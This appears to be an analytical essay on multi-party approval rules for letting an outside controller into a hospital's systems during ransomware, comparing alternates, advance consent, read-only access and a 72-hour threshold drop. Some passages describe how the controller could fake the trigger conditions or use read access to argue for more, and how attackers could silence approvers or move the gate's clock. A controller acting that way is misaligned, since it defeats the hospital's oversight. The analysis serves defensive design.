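Customer Lockbox and AWS Multi-party approval normally refuse a request if approvers don't respond. This prevents an attacker from gaining access just because nobody answers. But an attacker who wants to keep the controller out can exploit the same rule by stopping approvers from responding, and the ransomware may have this effect if it disables the hospital's paging system.

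Alternates help on the same night. Adding two changes the rule to 3-of-7. At the 20% night absence rate used earlier, this cuts the share of genuine requests that fail from 5.8% to 0.47%. If the gate pages all seven at once, the average wait for three approvals drops to 31 minutes. Wrongful admissions become slightly more common, which seems acceptable on most nights. The alternates need a separate way to receive messages, or the same failure could cut off all seven.

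Azure ignores approvers the customer appoints after it starts processing a request. A similar rule for the hospital's alternates would stop an attacker from adding an accomplice during a request, but it would also stop an honest administrator from adding the deputy head of security at 03:00.

At the start of each month, the approvers could consent in advance by signing a grant that lets the controller isolate the pharmacy server and rebuild its database on a separate copy. The grant would take effect only if the fixed program found that its test files no longer opened and the technician on duty pressed a button in the server room. The controller could then start work within minutes. But the grant could be misused like the stockpiled approvals in the Drift attack. An attacker who can encrypt the pharmacy's files can meet the first condition, which leaves one technician, who may be tired, as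 the only safeguard. The hospital should so limit advance consent to actions whose worst outcome it could accept.

Unlike in Microsoft's emergency exception, the hospital, not the outsider, defines and detects the emergency. The controller should not have access to the test files or the program that checks them, because with either it could create the conditions that let it in.

Read-only access is another way to limit the damage. The controller could examine the network logs, work out how the ransomware was spreading and tell the technician which cables to unplug. It couldn't restore the pharmacy by itself, but it might keep the attack from reaching the infusion pumps. AWS's read-only vault protects the original backups from damage, but the recovery account can still copy them. The hospital would therefore have to block outgoing connections and exclude patient records. The controller could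 also use what it read to make a more persuasive case for full access.

### When 3-of-5 becomes 2-of-5 after 72 hours

A lower threshold after a delay is attractive because approvers can disappear for good. Liquid's reserve, for example, has backup keys that become usable only after a delay. In the hospital's version, the gate would immediately notify all five approvers of a request. If fewer than three had signed after 72 hours, two signatures would be enough.

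Suppose a thief has copied the signing keys of two approvers and sends a forged request at 09:00 on the Friday before a holiday. Under a fixed 3-of-5 rule, the thief still needs a third approver's signature or key. With the fallback, the two stolen keys are enough to open the gate at 09:00 on Monday unless somebody objects. The thief only has to keep the other three approvers from objecting, perhaps by disabling the service that notifies them. That is probably easier than fooling a third approver, because one fault in that service can keep all three from learning of the request.

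How many people the thief has to silence depends on how many refusals cancel the drop to two signatures.

| Refusals that cancel the drop | Honest approvers the thief must silence | Dishonest approvers who could cancel a genuine drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Three | One |
| Two | Two | Two |
| Three | One | Three |
| The drop is automatic | None | Refusals have no effect |

If the threshold drops automatically, the rule is effectively 2-of-5 with a three-day wait. If one refusal can cancel the drop, a ransomware gang can block the fallback by bribing one approver. Requiring two refusals prevents this, but a thief with two approvals can still get in by silencing two of the other three approvers over a long weekend.

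At the earlier figure of 2% for subverted approvers, a 3-of-5 rule admits 0.008% of bad requests and a 2-of-5 rule admits 0.38%, about fifty times as many. If attackers who control two approvers can force the threshold down from three to two in 10% of cases, the overall rate is about 0.045%, or six times the rate under a fixed 3-of-5 rule.

In the earlier example, one request in ten is bad, and a wrongful admission does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a genuine request. At the 20% absence rate, the drop rescues about 46 genuine requests out of every 1,000 requests, good and bad. If attackers could force it every time, the extra wrongful admissions would do as much harm as blocking 376 genuine requests. The drop is therefore worthwhile only if attackers can force it less than about one time in eight. Even that limit is too generous, because it assumes that absent approvers stay away for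 three days and that help on the fourth day is as useful as help on the first night.

Alternates do better than the drop on both counts. A 3-of-7 rule blocks fewer genuine requests than 2-of-5 (0.47% against 0.67%) and admits far fewer bad ones (0.026% against 0.38%), and it works immediately. The drop might still be useful if a fire or epidemic leaves the hospital with fewer than three working approvers. Even then, it would be safer to let the remaining two approve only read-only entry.

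The gate cannot reliably tell an approver who has lost a phone from one whose phone an attacker has blocked. It could start the 72 hours only after all five approvers confirm receiving the notice, but then the fallback would not work if any of them had really disappeared. Sending notices by several routes makes approvers harder to silence, especially if one route is a person visiting their homes.

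If the approvers sign with a split key, the hospital would need a second key with a 2-of-5 threshold, which the gate would accept only after the delay. Any two approvers could produce a valid signature with that key from the first day. Only the gate's clock would enforce the delay, so an attacker who moved the clock forward could skip the wait. If the gate counts separate signatures instead, the hospital doesn't need a second key, but the clock is just as important.

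### Whether delay is protection or harm

One view is that the rule is partly meant to cause delay. Approvers need time to check whether the emergency is real, and anyone who wants the controller admitted wrongly has reason to hurry them. The IACR's original rule fits this view because it put protection against collusion ahead of a guaranteed result. The association lost a month, but under that rule no two people could read members' votes.

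The opposing view is that a controller can't protect anyone if nobody can reach it. AWS had to build a recovery route because measures that stop an attacker can also lock out the owner. A lockout does more harm if the hospital's staff have come to rely on the controller.

The first view is persuasive only if somebody uses the delay to check. An hour's delay can prevent a wrongful admission if a pharmacist goes downstairs to check the server, but it only gives the ransomware more time to spread if all five approvers are asleep. With advance consent, the hospital could let the controller isolate a server within minutes but still require three approvals before any grave action.

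The hospital can also make waiting less dangerous by keeping printed drug charts, an offline copy of current prescriptions and a stock of common medicines on each ward. It can't sign its grants months ahead, as the root zone's operator did to get through its 75-hour delay. If the wards can manage until noon with these backups, a 3-of-5 rule with two alternates and refusal by default is probably enough, without the drop to two signatures. If patients would come to harm within half an hour, waking three people will often take too long. The hospital would then need local staff who can act on their own, or narrow advance consent that it has already tested.
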